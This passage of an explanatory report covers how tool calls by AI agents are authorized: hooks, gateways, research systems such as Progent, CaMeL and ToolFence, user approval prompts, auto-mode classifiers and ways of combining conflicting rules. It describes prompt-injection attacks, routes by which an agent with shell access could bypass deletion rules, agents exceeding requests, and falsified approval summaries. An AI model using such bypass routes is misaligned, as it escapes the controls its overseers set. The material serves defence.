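| A hook in a software kit, which runs before each call | The tool, its arguments, the user, and any data the application can look up | Other agents, and what a shell command does once it starts |
| A gateway between hosts and servers | The tool, its arguments and the caller's credential, for every agent that connects through it | The conversation, the host's built-in tools, and any direct connection |
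| The host's own policy engine | The conversation and every tool, including built-in ones | Other hosts, and what a shell command does once it starts |

The developer's function above is a hook, and Classmethod's *I tried writing tool authorization for Strands Agents with Cedar policies* describes a similar one for Strands Agents, a kit for building agents. The hook turns each tool call into a Cedar request containing the user, the tool name, the arguments and session facts such as the hour and the number of calls so far. If it can't identify the user, it denies every tool.

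A gateway suits administrators better, because one rule there covers many agents regardless of who built them. The host's engine covers tools that never reach a gateway, such as a built-in file editor. For example, *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a runtime in which the model only proposes actions and the host authorizes them. The paper claims no formal guarantee of safety.

An agent with a shell can bypass a rule on `delete_records` in all three places. If it finds the database password on disk, it can run a database command directly instead of calling the tool. The hook and the host's engine receive only a request to run a command, and the gateway receives nothing. A developer could block commands that contain the word `DELETE`, but the agent could put the deletion in a script and run that. The agent at PocketOS took a similar route when it found a token and called Railway's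 API.

An agent could also get around a rule that names only `delete_records` by calling `execute_sql` on a second server connected to the same database. A gateway or host engine would receive that call, but the rule wouldn't apply to it.

Christodorescu and colleagues warn that checks on tool calls can leave gaps. Some tools are also too basic for useful rules. A browser agent may have only clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about where it may click does little to control what the click does. The researchers describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the HTTP requests the browser sends, using information from the website's developers.

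### What the NSA asks of administrators

Administrators can close many of these other routes. For instance, they can keep the database password away from the agent and let the database accept connections only from its MCP server. The US National Security Agency recommended many measures of this kind in guidance that it released on 20 May 2026. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) advises organisations to:

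- group tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle, and prefer local servers for private data
- send outgoing connections through a filtering proxy that permits only specific addresses and access methods
- check each call's arguments against a schema, expected ranges and the context in which the tool will use them
- isolate tools with operating system controls, and deny access to files and networks that a server doesn't need
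- log every tool call with its exact arguments and the identities involved, and feed the logs into existing security monitoring
- keep an inventory of agents and tools, and scan the network for unauthorised or unprotected MCP servers.

The proxy and the operating system controls matter most for an agent with a shell, because they apply no matter which program makes the connection or opens the file. But they can't replace rules about arguments, because an ordinary web proxy can't distinguish a search from a deletion on the same server.

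Proxies that do parse MCP could tell the two apart. The NSA advises caution with these proxies, especially where the data is sensitive, because they are at an early stage of development. Its advice is about inspecting tools' output for planted instructions, which is harder than comparing `environment` with a list. An administrator can therefore reasonably use such a proxy for simple rules and rely on network limits and database permissions to limit the damage if it fails.

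### Progent: rules over names and arguments

Progent is a research system that checks every tool call against a list of rules. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give each rule an effect (allow or forbid), a tool, conditions on the arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent can try something else. In simplified notation, with the fallbacks left out, the employee's company could write:

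```text
forbid delete_records when { not (environment in ["staging", "development"]) }
allow  delete_records when { rows.length <= 100 }
```

For a call to tool t with arguments v, Progent collects the rules for t and tests the forbid rules first. The result is:

P allows t(v) ⇔ no forbid rule for t matches v, and at least one allow rule for t matches v.

A request to delete 150 rows in staging matches neither rule, so Progent blocks it by default.

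The conditions can compare numbers, search lists and match text patterns, but they can't query a database. The developer's check for the test mark therefore couldn't be written as a condition unless the tool had an argument for the mark. Because the conditions are limited in this way, a solver can determine whether a new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. Progent uses this comparison to apply tighter rules automatically during a task and to require approval for looser ones.

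An organisation, a developer and a user can each add fixed rules, which apply in order of priority. If the organisation's rules don't mention a tool call, the decision passes to the next layer. An administrator who wants to prevent deletion therefore has to forbid it explicitly, because leaving the deletion tool off the organisation's allow list would let a lower layer permit it.

The researchers tested Progent with GPT-4o agents on two benchmarks, AgentDojo and ASB, which plant malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, Slack and office tasks, and ASB has ten agent scenarios.

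| Benchmark | Who wrote the rules | Attacks that succeeded without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | The researchers allowed non-sensitive read-only tools; a language model wrote the rest for each task | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB | A language model | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB | The researchers, by hand | 70.3% | 0% |

In the first two tests, the agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. Progent also simulated a careless user by accepting every proposal from the model to loosen the rules.

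The third row is the closest to a rule written by a developer. Most of the attacks that got past the model's rules on ASB used tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools. Shi, He and colleagues think even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing which tools to trust. A developer knows this because they chose the agent's tools. But the researchers wrote their rules for a benchmark they could inspect, while a developer has to write rules before seeing the attack.

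AgentDojo is also an easy test for rules fixed in advance. Xiang and colleagues point out that only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy. Progent also provides less benefit for models that are better at resisting planted instructions. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in 6.8% of cases without Progent and 0.5% with it.

Progent can run inside the agent's code or as a proxy that users set up themselves. The proxy requires no changes to the agent but, like any gateway, misses built-in tools that don't use MCP. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand.

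### CaMeL: a policy function for each tool

Progent's rules can check an email address against a list, but not where the model got the address. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented at Google DeepMind in 2025, can take the source into account. A model plans the task from the user's request alone, and the plan stays fixed while the agent works. The software that carries out the plan tracks where each value came from and marks those from untrusted sources.

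According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension to the system, CaMeL's policies are Python functions that inspect a tool call and return allow or deny with a reason. A policy for `send_email` could look like this, adapted from a simplified calendar example by Xiang and colleagues:

```python
def send_email_policy(tool_name, kwargs):
    if is_trusted(kwargs["recipient"]):
        return Allowed()
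    return Denied("The recipient is not trusted")
```

If an instruction planted in a customer's notes supplied the recipient's address, the policy would block the call because the address came from the query result.

But the origin of a value is only a rough guide to whether a call is right. CaMeL's policy for a money transfer in AgentDojo requires, roughly, that the recipient come only from the user and be allowed to see all the call's arguments. Xiang and colleagues show that this policy can block legitimate payments and allow manipulated ones. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the policy blocks the payment because the account details come from the email or its attachment. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for a bouquet, the recipient comes from the user, but the agent may look up the price online. The policy would then allow the payment even if a malicious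 page had inflated the amount.

Someone has to decide for each tool which arguments matter and which sources to trust. The policies are Python code attached to tools, so the application developer would most naturally make these decisions. A tool provider could supply a first version but wouldn't know which recipients a particular company trusts. An administrator who can't change the agent's code would have to ask the developer to change a policy.

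CaMeL also requires more extensive changes than a hook. Shi, He and colleagues note that developers have to alter the agent's internal architecture, and that the agent completes fewer tasks as a result. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the design assumes each tool has a clear meaning. `send_email` has one, but a tool that runs any shell command doesn't, because the command could do almost anything.

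### Amazon's gateway for administrators

AWS sells a product for setting rules that is meant for people who don't write the agent's code. Its March announcement, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), says that security, compliance and operations teams can set rules without changing the agent. The rules run in a gateway between the agent and its remote tools.

For the employee's assistant, it would work like this:

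1. The administrator writes the rules and attaches them to the gateway. Software checks them for logical errors and refuses to attach a faulty set.
2. The agent requests a list of tools. The gateway leaves out any tool that the rules would always deny. `delete_records` stays on the list, because the rules permit some deletions.
3. The agent calls a tool. The gateway checks the user's identity, the tool and the arguments, and lets the call through only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it.
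4. The gateway logs the decision.

The administrator's Cedar rule above would therefore need a second rule that permits deletions in staging. AWS explains that the forbid rule guards against a later mistake, even though the gateway already denies everything by default. If a colleague adds a broad rule that permits every tool, the ban on production deletions still holds.

Cedar has no loops and stores no data between decisions, which lets software analyse rules mathematically. In one of AWS's examples, a rule permits a refund only if the customer's tier is both gold and platinum, and the analysis reports that this rule can never permit anything. In another, a discount rule excludes limited-edition products, and an administrator narrows the exclusion to orders of more than 200 items. Although this adds a condition, it lets through an order of 73 limited-edition items that the old rule blocked,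 and the analysis labels the new version more permissive.

A check for contradictions can't tell whether a rule matches what its author meant, though. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds may be "$500 or less", but the rule tests for an amount below 500 and so refuses a refund of exactly $500. The check would miss this error because the rule is logically sound. This error is harmless, and a customer would soon complain. The check would also miss a wrong entry in the list of test databases, which could expose live data.

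AWS has since extended Cedar into a language called Dogwood, whose rules can also consider earlier calls in a session. InfoQ (2026) describes how such rules can fail when an agent makes several calls at once. Suppose an administrator limits an agent to 100 deleted rows per session, and the agent sends three simultaneous calls to delete 60 rows each. If the rule counts only completed deletions, the total is still zero when each call is checked, so all three pass and the agent deletes 180 rows. The rule has to count requested deletions instead. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, administrators can first run such a rule in a mode that logs its decisions without enforcing them, which helps them find legitimate calls that it would block.

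AWS doesn't appear to have published figures on how many attacks or mistakes these rules stop in practice. The case for the product rests on its design, which covers only calls that go through the gateway.

### Firefox's built-in policies

Administrators can edit AgentCore's rules at any time. Mozilla, which is both platform and application developer for the AI assistant in its Firefox browser, instead ships the assistant's rules as part of the browser's source code. Mozilla's *Security Policy Authorship Guide* explains that changes to these rules go through the same review as any other code change. Firefox doesn't load the rules from the network or from anywhere users can edit, and users can't add their own.

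One example policy in the guide covers a tool that reads web pages. It lets the tool open only addresses on a list that the browser keeps for the session. If a malicious page contained an instruction to open an attacker's address, the browser would block the call unless the address was already on the list. If the list is missing, the check fails and the browser blocks the call.

Locking the rules helps when a browser has many users who aren't security experts, because a website can't get them to loosen a rule and every copy of a given version behaves the same way. But a company can't add its own rule about internal sites to this file, and correcting a bad rule presumably requires a browser update.

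The engine also allows any call that no policy denies. The guide advises policy authors to "deny by default", but they can do this only within the policies they write, so a new tool that no policy mentions would run freely. Code reviewers could catch the omission when the tool is added, which makes the default less risky here than in a product that lets users connect any server.

### Open-ended tasks and outer bounds

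A developer can write precise rules for an assistant that deletes test rows, but many agents have broader purposes. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find out why a service keeps crashing. It discovers that the crash occurs only in production and that the evidence is in a log file there. It can tell which code to inspect or change only after reading the log, so nobody could have listed the necessary files when the task began. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the more general objection that agents combine tools as they go and can open any web address, so there is no fixed set of actions to write rules about.

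Developers and administrators can still set outer limits without foreseeing the task. Xiang and colleagues themselves mention two that are easy to enforce in code: the agent may never write outside the workspace, and it may never contact a domain that isn't on an approved list. AWS calls such limits a "safety envelope" within which the agent can work freely. The employee's company can likewise forbid deletion in production without predicting why an agent might attempt it.

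This reply is convincing for a small number of serious harms. The bounds depend on facts about the company, such as which databases are live, that change much more slowly than users' requests. The bounds also have to be narrow. A ban on all access to production would stop the debugging agent from reading its log, while a ban on deleting production data would not. Even a narrow ban blocks some legitimate work, such as deleting the employee's 40 test rows. The company would have to move those rows to a test database or authorize someone to make an exception.

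Good bounds also take time to write. *Tether* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing rules on agents, notes that security specialists took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, which restricts what programs can do on Linux. Tether's developers repeatedly ran their test policy on the benchmark's recorded tasks and revised it until it met their safety requirements without blocking too much legitimate work. An administrator can do the same with logs of real calls, but those logs contain only tasks people have already tried.

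## Decisions left to the user

An administrator can decide in advance that no agent may delete rows in production, but only the employee using the agent knows why a particular set of 40 rows should be deleted. The rows may be left over from a finished test, or the employee may want to remove them for a demonstration and recreate them afterwards. The employee also knows which losses are tolerable. Rebuilding a few test rows might take ten minutes, while sending a summary to the wrong person could cause serious trouble.

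Users can turn this knowledge into limits in several ways:

| How the user sets a limit | What the user decides | What the user doesn't decide |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each call | Whether this call runs | Nothing, if the prompt is accurate and the user reads it |
| "Always allow" | Whether a tool or type of command may run from now on | The arguments of later calls |
| Read-only mode | Whether the agent may change anything | Which data the agent reads |
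| Automatic mode | Whether a model may answer prompts in the user's place | Most individual calls |
| The request itself | What the task is | Anything the request leaves out |

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) looked at 15 production systems that pause for approval and found that most ask about single commands or calls. Approving each one separately gives the user the most control but also the most prompts, which is why hosts offer "always allow".

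On some hosts, whether an agent needs the user's approval depends on where it is working. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, its agents can edit files in the user's project folders freely, but they must ask before writing elsewhere in the home directory or submitting a workflow. The restriction on other folders also protects the approval prompts, because an agent that could edit its own configuration might give itself more permissions.

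A read-only mode needs no judgement about individual calls. It would have prevented the deletion of Testa's record, but the employee couldn't have used it for this task. The Model Context Protocol maintainers put uptake of GitHub's read-only mode at about 17% of users. Many of the rest presumably want their agents to write something, so the low uptake doesn't show that they are careless.

### What approval rates show

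Most public figures on how people answer prompts are about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, says that users accept 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The two figures may describe different groups, because users who disliked prompts could switch to an automatic mode in the meantime, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful.

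Users who read prompts carefully can also have a high approval rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 prompts are for harmful calls. A careful user rejects those 10 and another 290 that are harmless but unwanted. A careless user rejects 300 prompts at random and on average catches 0.3 of the 10 harmful calls. Both users approve 97% of prompts, and telling them apart requires knowing which calls were harmful.

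Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, and takes this as a sign that they examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, so users could reject more plans even if they read both equally carefully.

In one experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what the testers thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

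The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people at work might do better. But the testers also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual. The decline during a session fits approval fatigue, but testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline could come from these testers making up more of the people answering later prompts. Even so, 13.6% is so low that a click on "approve" is weak evidence that the user has judged the call.

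Many users turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions, and that 62% of users have either used this mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, which covers an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users fully auto-approve about 20% of sessions. It adds that experienced users give the agent more freedom without intervening much more often.

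Written rules can be just as permissive. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that allows certain shell commands without a prompt. Anthropic says that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which amounts to nearly the same thing. It's unclear whether the last two figures are shares of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about a quarter or about half of users have allowed almost any command, perhaps without realising it.

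### When a model answers for the user

Since August 14, new Claude Code sessions on most of Anthropic's non-enterprise subscriptions have started in auto mode unless someone has chosen another default. In this mode, a classifier model decides whether a tool call may run. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps.

Anthropic describes the process as follows:

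1. Tools on a fixed list of harmless ones, such as file search, run at once, as do edits inside the project folder.
2. For other calls, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might talk it into a bad decision, or the tools' results, which might contain planted instructions.
3. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it would block the call, it considers the case again with more reasoning.
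4. If it still blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the host asks the user.

In the employee's task, the classifier would receive a request to delete 40 test rows and a call with 40 row numbers. It wouldn't receive the search result, so it couldn't detect that row 2210 belongs to Testa. An employee could notice this if a prompt showed the names.

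*Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a system that gives its approving model more information, including shortened tool results and a report of what the command did when the system ran it. The system keeps the command's changes only if the model approves. Such a model might notice Testa, but planted text can also reach it. Its protection against that text is an instruction to treat everything it reads as evidence.

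In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. Blocking everything would also score well on this test, but the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls by Anthropic staff in the company's March test.

For the same March report, Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond the user's request. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but overestimated what the user had consented to, which is something the user knows best. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite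 the project's history.

Anthropic's other comparisons are harder to interpret. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people may choose different modes for different kinds of work, and a model graded the harm. In a test by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 planted instructions succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But even without auto mode, such instructions succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time, so the classifier had almost no room to improve the result.

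Anthropic has a commercial interest in auto mode, because agents get more done when they stop less often. Still, it advises users to review high-stakes changes to production themselves, and it wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully. The evidence supports that distinction, since the classifier probably reviews actions better than a hurried user but worse than an attentive one.

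### What the user approves and what runs

Even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing if the approval prompt doesn't match the tool call. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, points out that a coding agent itself writes the summary that the user approves. If the agent is following someone else's instructions, that summary may be false. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (2026) describes Weng's solution as a separate program that shows the user the real action and ties the approval to the command that runs. Weng calls the work a proof of concept.

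Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) argue in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that executes. They examined how ten software systems for running agents handle approvals. In four of the eight systems where they could check, the action could still change after the user had approved it.

Their own system, ASU, puts a gateway between the agent and its tools. For the employee's deletion, it would work like this:

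1. The gateway turns the proposed call into a standard description that includes the tool and all 40 row numbers.
2. It creates an approval card from that description. The agent can add an explanation, but only in a box marked as untrusted.
3. The employee approves on a phone, which signs a hash of the description.
4. The gateway runs the stored call once. A call with a different list of rows needs a new approval.

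The researchers replayed attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark in which the agent misdescribed what it was doing. When a simulated approver compared the card with the task, 54% of attacks succeeded with a card written by the agent and 3% with ASU's card. But when a simulated approver believed the agent's explanation, ASU's card was no better than the agent's own, and 54% of attacks succeeded. Removing the explanation reduced this to 5%. If people are meant to check the facts, the host may therefore do better to leave out the agent's explanation.

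Kodathala and colleagues also asked 15 language models to approve or refuse requests. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. With the card, they refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. Without the refusals caused by that text, the rate would have been about 2%.

These tests involved no people, so they don't show how often a real user would notice a problem on the card. The simulated approver gave in to floods of requests in 45% to 60% of trials, despite ASU's limits on how many requests an agent can send. Showing the card on a phone instead of the agent's computer made no measurable difference, but the tests assumed that nobody had tampered with the computer's screen.

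An approval can also go out of date when the data changes. Suppose `delete_records` took a filter such as "name contains test", and the employee approved it when 40 rows matched. If a colleague added five matching rows before the call ran, the agent would delete 45. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this stale consent and proposes trial runs of risky calls to find out what they would do. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) presents EffectMatch, which makes each approval valid for one execution and cancels it if relevant circumstances change. For example, if a company approves payment of an invoice and then blocks the vendor, EffectMatch cancels the approval.

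An "always allow" approval is more exposed to such changes because it lasts longer. *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* examined the history of 20 public code repositories in which a file that a user might approve, such as a deployment script, relied on other files. Of 542 updates that changed any of these files, 296 (55%) left the main file unchanged. An approval tied only to the main file would have stayed valid through all 296, even though the approved command might now do something else. The total depends heavily on one repository, but the share is still 44% without it. Tying the approval to every relevant file would have meant asking the user again after about one update in ten, which seems reasonable for a command that changes live systems.

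Accurate prompts also don't show the combined effect of several calls. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that a user who approves calls one at a time may not see that the latest one completes something the user has forbidden. It proposes showing the user the combined effect instead.

### Limits taken from the request

The employee's request already contains some limits. It mentions test rows and a summary, and it might name the person who should receive the summary. ToolFence, the system by Li and colleagues that keeps its own list of reviewed tools, uses such details to set limits without asking the user further questions:

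1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a separate model receives the request and the reviewed tool list. It writes a set of permissions for this task.
2. Each permission specifies a tool, the kind of effect it may have, how often the agent may use it, and where each argument may come from. A sensitive argument must match a value in the request or a trusted record, or come from the output of a particular tool. The agent can choose the others freely.
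3. When the agent proposes a call, ordinary software compares it with the permissions. No language model is involved in this step.
4. If the call breaks a limit, the software refuses it. If the task seems to need a permission that is missing, another model reviews the proposal and may add a narrow one. The agent then has to propose the call again.

A call c can use a permission γ only if

stage(c, γ) ∧ tool(c, γ) ∧ arguments(c, γ) ∧ κ > 0,

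where the first three conditions require that the call fits the current stage of the task, the permitted tool and effect, and the permitted sources of arguments. κ is the number of uses left. If the employee asked for one deletion and a summary to `manager@example.com`, the permissions might be:

| Tool | Main argument | Where it may come from | Uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `query_customers` | Filter | The agent's choice | No limit |
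| `delete_records` | Row numbers | Output of `query_customers` | 1 |
| `send_email` | Recipient | The address in the request | 1 |

An instruction in a customer's notes to mail the list to an outside address would fail because that address isn't in the request. A second deletion would fail because the agent has used up its permission. But ToolFence would let the agent delete Testa's record, since row 2210 did come from the search. ToolFence limits the agent to what the request seems to allow, but it can't check whether the agent has picked the right rows.

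The researchers tested ToolFence on four benchmarks with several models. These are the results for Qwen3-max:

| Benchmark and type of attack | Attacks that succeeded, without → with ToolFence | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: instructions in data | 21.2% → 0.0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |
| ASB: instructions in data or the agent's memory | 40.2% → 4.2% | 71.5% → 67.2% |
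| MCPTox: instructions in tool descriptions | 38.1% → 6.1% | 67.2% → 65.4% |
| AgentLAB: instructions spread over many steps | 76.3% → 29.4% | 62.4% → 61.1% |

The argument checks provided much of the protection. On ASB with another model, Llama 3.3, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time with the full system and 24.0% without these checks. Without the ability to add permissions, the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 44.3% to 35.8%, because the first set of permissions often left out a legitimate step.

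ToolFence also slows the agent down. On 200 AgentDojo cases, the average task took 10.3 seconds with ToolFence instead of 6.3, or 1.63 times as long. CaMeL, which tracks where every value comes from, took 81.7 seconds. On ASB, having a model judge every call took twice as long as ToolFence and let slightly more attacks through.

The AgentLAB result shows that this approach is weakest when an attacker spreads instructions over several records. Together, those instructions can make a harmful step look necessary, and the reviewing model may then add a permission that is too broad. ToolFence may also do worse against a determined attacker than it did on the other benchmarks, whose attacks weren't designed to defeat it.

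In a smaller test, ToolFence allowed five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as a new landlord's. The attacker had in effect deceived the user before the agent started, and a system that takes its limits from the request can't correct for that.

### Whether the user should have the last word

The case for letting users decide is clearest with personal data. If someone asks an agent to delete old photos from their own laptop, they know whether the photos matter and will bear the loss if they are wrong. A provider or platform that refused would be replacing the owner's decision with a guess. Users who find the checks too restrictive may also turn them off. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of prompts, were moving towards bypassing permission checks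 entirely.

Users often don't know what a tool does. Someone approving a deletion may assume that a backup exists, while the provider knows that the same call deletes the backups too. Better confirmation prompts can partly address this. A user who reads that the deletion is permanent and includes the backups can make an informed choice.

Better prompts don't answer the other objection, that the loss may fall on someone else. If the agent deletes Testa's record or mails the customer list to a stranger, the employee's company and its customers suffer most of the harm. The employee's knowledge of the task is still useful, but it doesn't give the employee a right to accept that risk on others' behalf.

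The case for giving the user the last word is therefore much stronger when they refuse a call than when they approve one. A refusal usually just leaves a task unfinished, and the user can judge well whether that matters. Approval deserves similar weight only if the user has seen what will happen and the possible loss is mainly their own. Users who choose "Always allow" have rarely seen what will happen, and the loss from the employee's deletion in a shared customer database would not be mainly the employee's.

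Claude Code's auto mode partly reflects this difference. Its classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, even if the user asks for them. The user can still switch to another mode or run the command personally. Having to do so makes the decision more deliberate but doesn't protect customers from a determined employee. Organisations can also forbid other actions, which an employee in auto mode then can't authorise by asking.

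## Combining rules when the parties disagree about one call

The model has proposed deleting 40 test rows from the production database. The administrator denies deletion in production, the platform asks the user by default, and the application developer and the user both allow the call. The tool provider's "destructive" label is only a declaration, not a decision about the call. That leaves the host with four decisions, and how it combines them determines whether the rows are deleted.

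### Four combining rules

Most systems use one of these rules or a mixture of them:

- Under "strictest answer wins", deny beats ask, and ask beats allow.
- Under "first matching rule wins", the host reads a list from the top and stops at the first rule that covers the call. Many firewalls work this way.
- Under "most specific rule wins", the rule that covers the narrowest set of calls decides, so an exception beats a general rule.
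- Under "higher-ranked author wins", the host takes the answer of the highest-ranked party that has a rule for the call.

The table applies them to the 40 rows, counting the platform's default as a rule.

| Combining rule | Order or ranking assumed | Whose answer decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest answer wins | None needed | Administrator | Deny |
| First matching rule wins | The platform's built-in rules come first | Platform | Ask |
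| Most specific rule wins | None | Administrator or developer | Undecided |
| Higher-ranked author wins | The administrator ranks first | Administrator | Deny |
| Higher-ranked author wins | The user ranks first, as on a personal computer | User | Allow |

Choosing the most specific rule fails here because the two narrowest rules overlap and neither is a special case of the other. The administrator's rule covers deletions in production, and the developer's covers deletions of test rows. Some test rows are in staging, and some production rows belong to real customers. The host would need a tie-break, which is another combining rule.

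Ranking authors is first match with the list sorted by author. Both methods let an "allow" near the top override a "deny" further down, so reordering the lines or the parties can change the result.

### Taking the strictest answer

Write the order as deny < ask < allow. If S is the set of parties that have a rule for the call, and aᵢ is party i's answer, the result is

r = min { aᵢ : i ∈ S }.

The host can compare the answers in any order and get the same minimum. If the result so far is r and another party answers b, the new result is min(r, b), which is never above r. A new party can therefore turn "allow" into "ask" or "deny" but not the reverse, so a badly written rule can block work but can't undo another party's ban.

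Strictest-wins also arises without anyone choosing it when checks run in different places. A call may have to pass the host, the administrator's gateway and the provider's server in turn. The host's permission makes no difference if the gateway drops the call, nor does the administrator's if the token lacks the delete scope. The parties can choose a different way to combine rules only when the same software evaluates them. This works cleanly except for "ask" rules, because the host and the server may each ask the user about the same deletion.

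A party that has no rule for a call is silent, and software should not record its silence as "allow". The two look alike while somebody else denies or asks, since neither changes the minimum. They differ when nobody has a rule. If the provider adds a tool called `merge_customers` tomorrow and the host counts silence as "allow", the tool will run as though every party had approved it. Counting silence as "deny" would be just as bad, because every party would have to approve every tool, including tools it has no opinion about. The host should instead leave silent parties out and use a separate default when nobody has given an answer:

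```python
RANK = {"deny": 0, "ask": 1, "allow": 2}

def combine(answers, default="deny"):
    given = [a for a in answers if a is not None]
    return min(given, key=RANK.get) if given else default
```

This default is the only case in which a new rule can make the result more permissive. The host denies `merge_customers` while no party has a rule for it, but the call runs once a single party allows it. An organisation that wants to prevent this has to restrict who may write "allow" rules.

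The platform's "ask" usually works as a default of this kind. If it were a rule, the user's "always allow" could never take effect, because "ask" is stricter. So if the administrator had no rule against deletion in production, most hosts would delete the 40 rows without asking the user.

The price of taking the strictest answer is that wrong refusals add up. If each of five parties wrongly blocks 2% of good calls, and their errors are independent, together they block

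1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

The rate of wrong refusals would be 2% if all five parties made the same mistakes and 10% if no two ever did, so independence is close to the worst case. For a task that needs 20 calls, the chance of finishing without a wrong refusal would fall from 67% with one party to 13% with five. This somewhat overstates the problem because a bad rule tends to block the same kind of call repeatedly, and tasks that don't need that kind of call are unaffected.

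Extra parties also catch more harmful calls. If each one independently stopped half of them, five would stop about 97%. Independence is less realistic here, and the true share is probably lower, because an attack that gets past one check often gets past others that rely on the same facts.

### XACML and Cedar

Designers of access control systems faced this problem long before agents did. XACML, a policy language standardised by the industry body OASIS, has authors choose a combining algorithm by name. In simplified form, its main algorithms would treat the deletion like this:

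| XACML algorithm | How it works | Result for the 40 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | One denial outweighs any number of permissions | Deny |
| Permit-overrides | One permission outweighs any number of denials | Permit |
| First-applicable | The first policy that covers the request decides | Depends on the order |
| Only-one-applicable | Returns an error if more than one policy covers the request | Error |
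| Deny-unless-permit | Permits if anyone permits, and otherwise denies | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Denies if anyone denies, and otherwise permits | Deny |

The last two differ from the first two mainly in that they always return a permission or a denial, even when there is no clear answer. XACML has no "ask" result, but a permission can carry an obligation, such as getting a person's approval. If the enforcing software can't meet the obligation, it must refuse the request.

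XACML also distinguishes a policy that doesn't apply from one that the software couldn't evaluate, for instance because a database lookup failed. Under deny-overrides, if a rule that might have denied the request can't be evaluated, the combined result won't be a permit, even if another rule allows the request.

Cedar, the language used for the administrator's rule in Amazon's gateway, always combines rules in the same way. It allows a call only if at least one rule permits it and no rule forbids it. The strictest rule therefore wins regardless of the order of the rules, and the default is to refuse. Cedar has no "ask" option.

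Cedar is more lenient about errors, because it skips any rule that causes an error during evaluation, even one that forbids an action. If a call had no `environment` argument, the administrator's ban would cause an error, Cedar would skip it, and a broad permission elsewhere could allow the deletion. The argument is required in this example, and Cedar's validator can warn about optional ones before deployment, so the risk is mostly in rules that nobody has validated. GitHub's *Agent Safety* instead advises developers to deny the action whenever a check fails or gives an ambiguous result. It also recommends combining the policies of the organisation, the team and the agent by taking the most restrictive.

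### Who can loosen whose rule in coding agents

Coding agents have some of the most detailed public documentation on how conflicting rules combine. Anthropic describes the order in which Claude Code applies rules, OpenAI's *Rules* covers shell commands in Codex, and Google's *Policy engine* covers Gemini CLI, its command-line agent. Kiro, another coding agent, also documents its order.

| Host | How it combines permission rules | Can a user's "allow" override an administrator's "deny"? | Can an administrator's "allow" override a user's "deny"? |
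|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Strictest answer | No | No |
| Codex, for shell commands | Strictest answer | No | No, administrators can't write "allow" |
| Kiro | Strictest answer | No | No, administrators can't write "allow" |
| Gemini CLI | Highest-ranked author | No | Yes |

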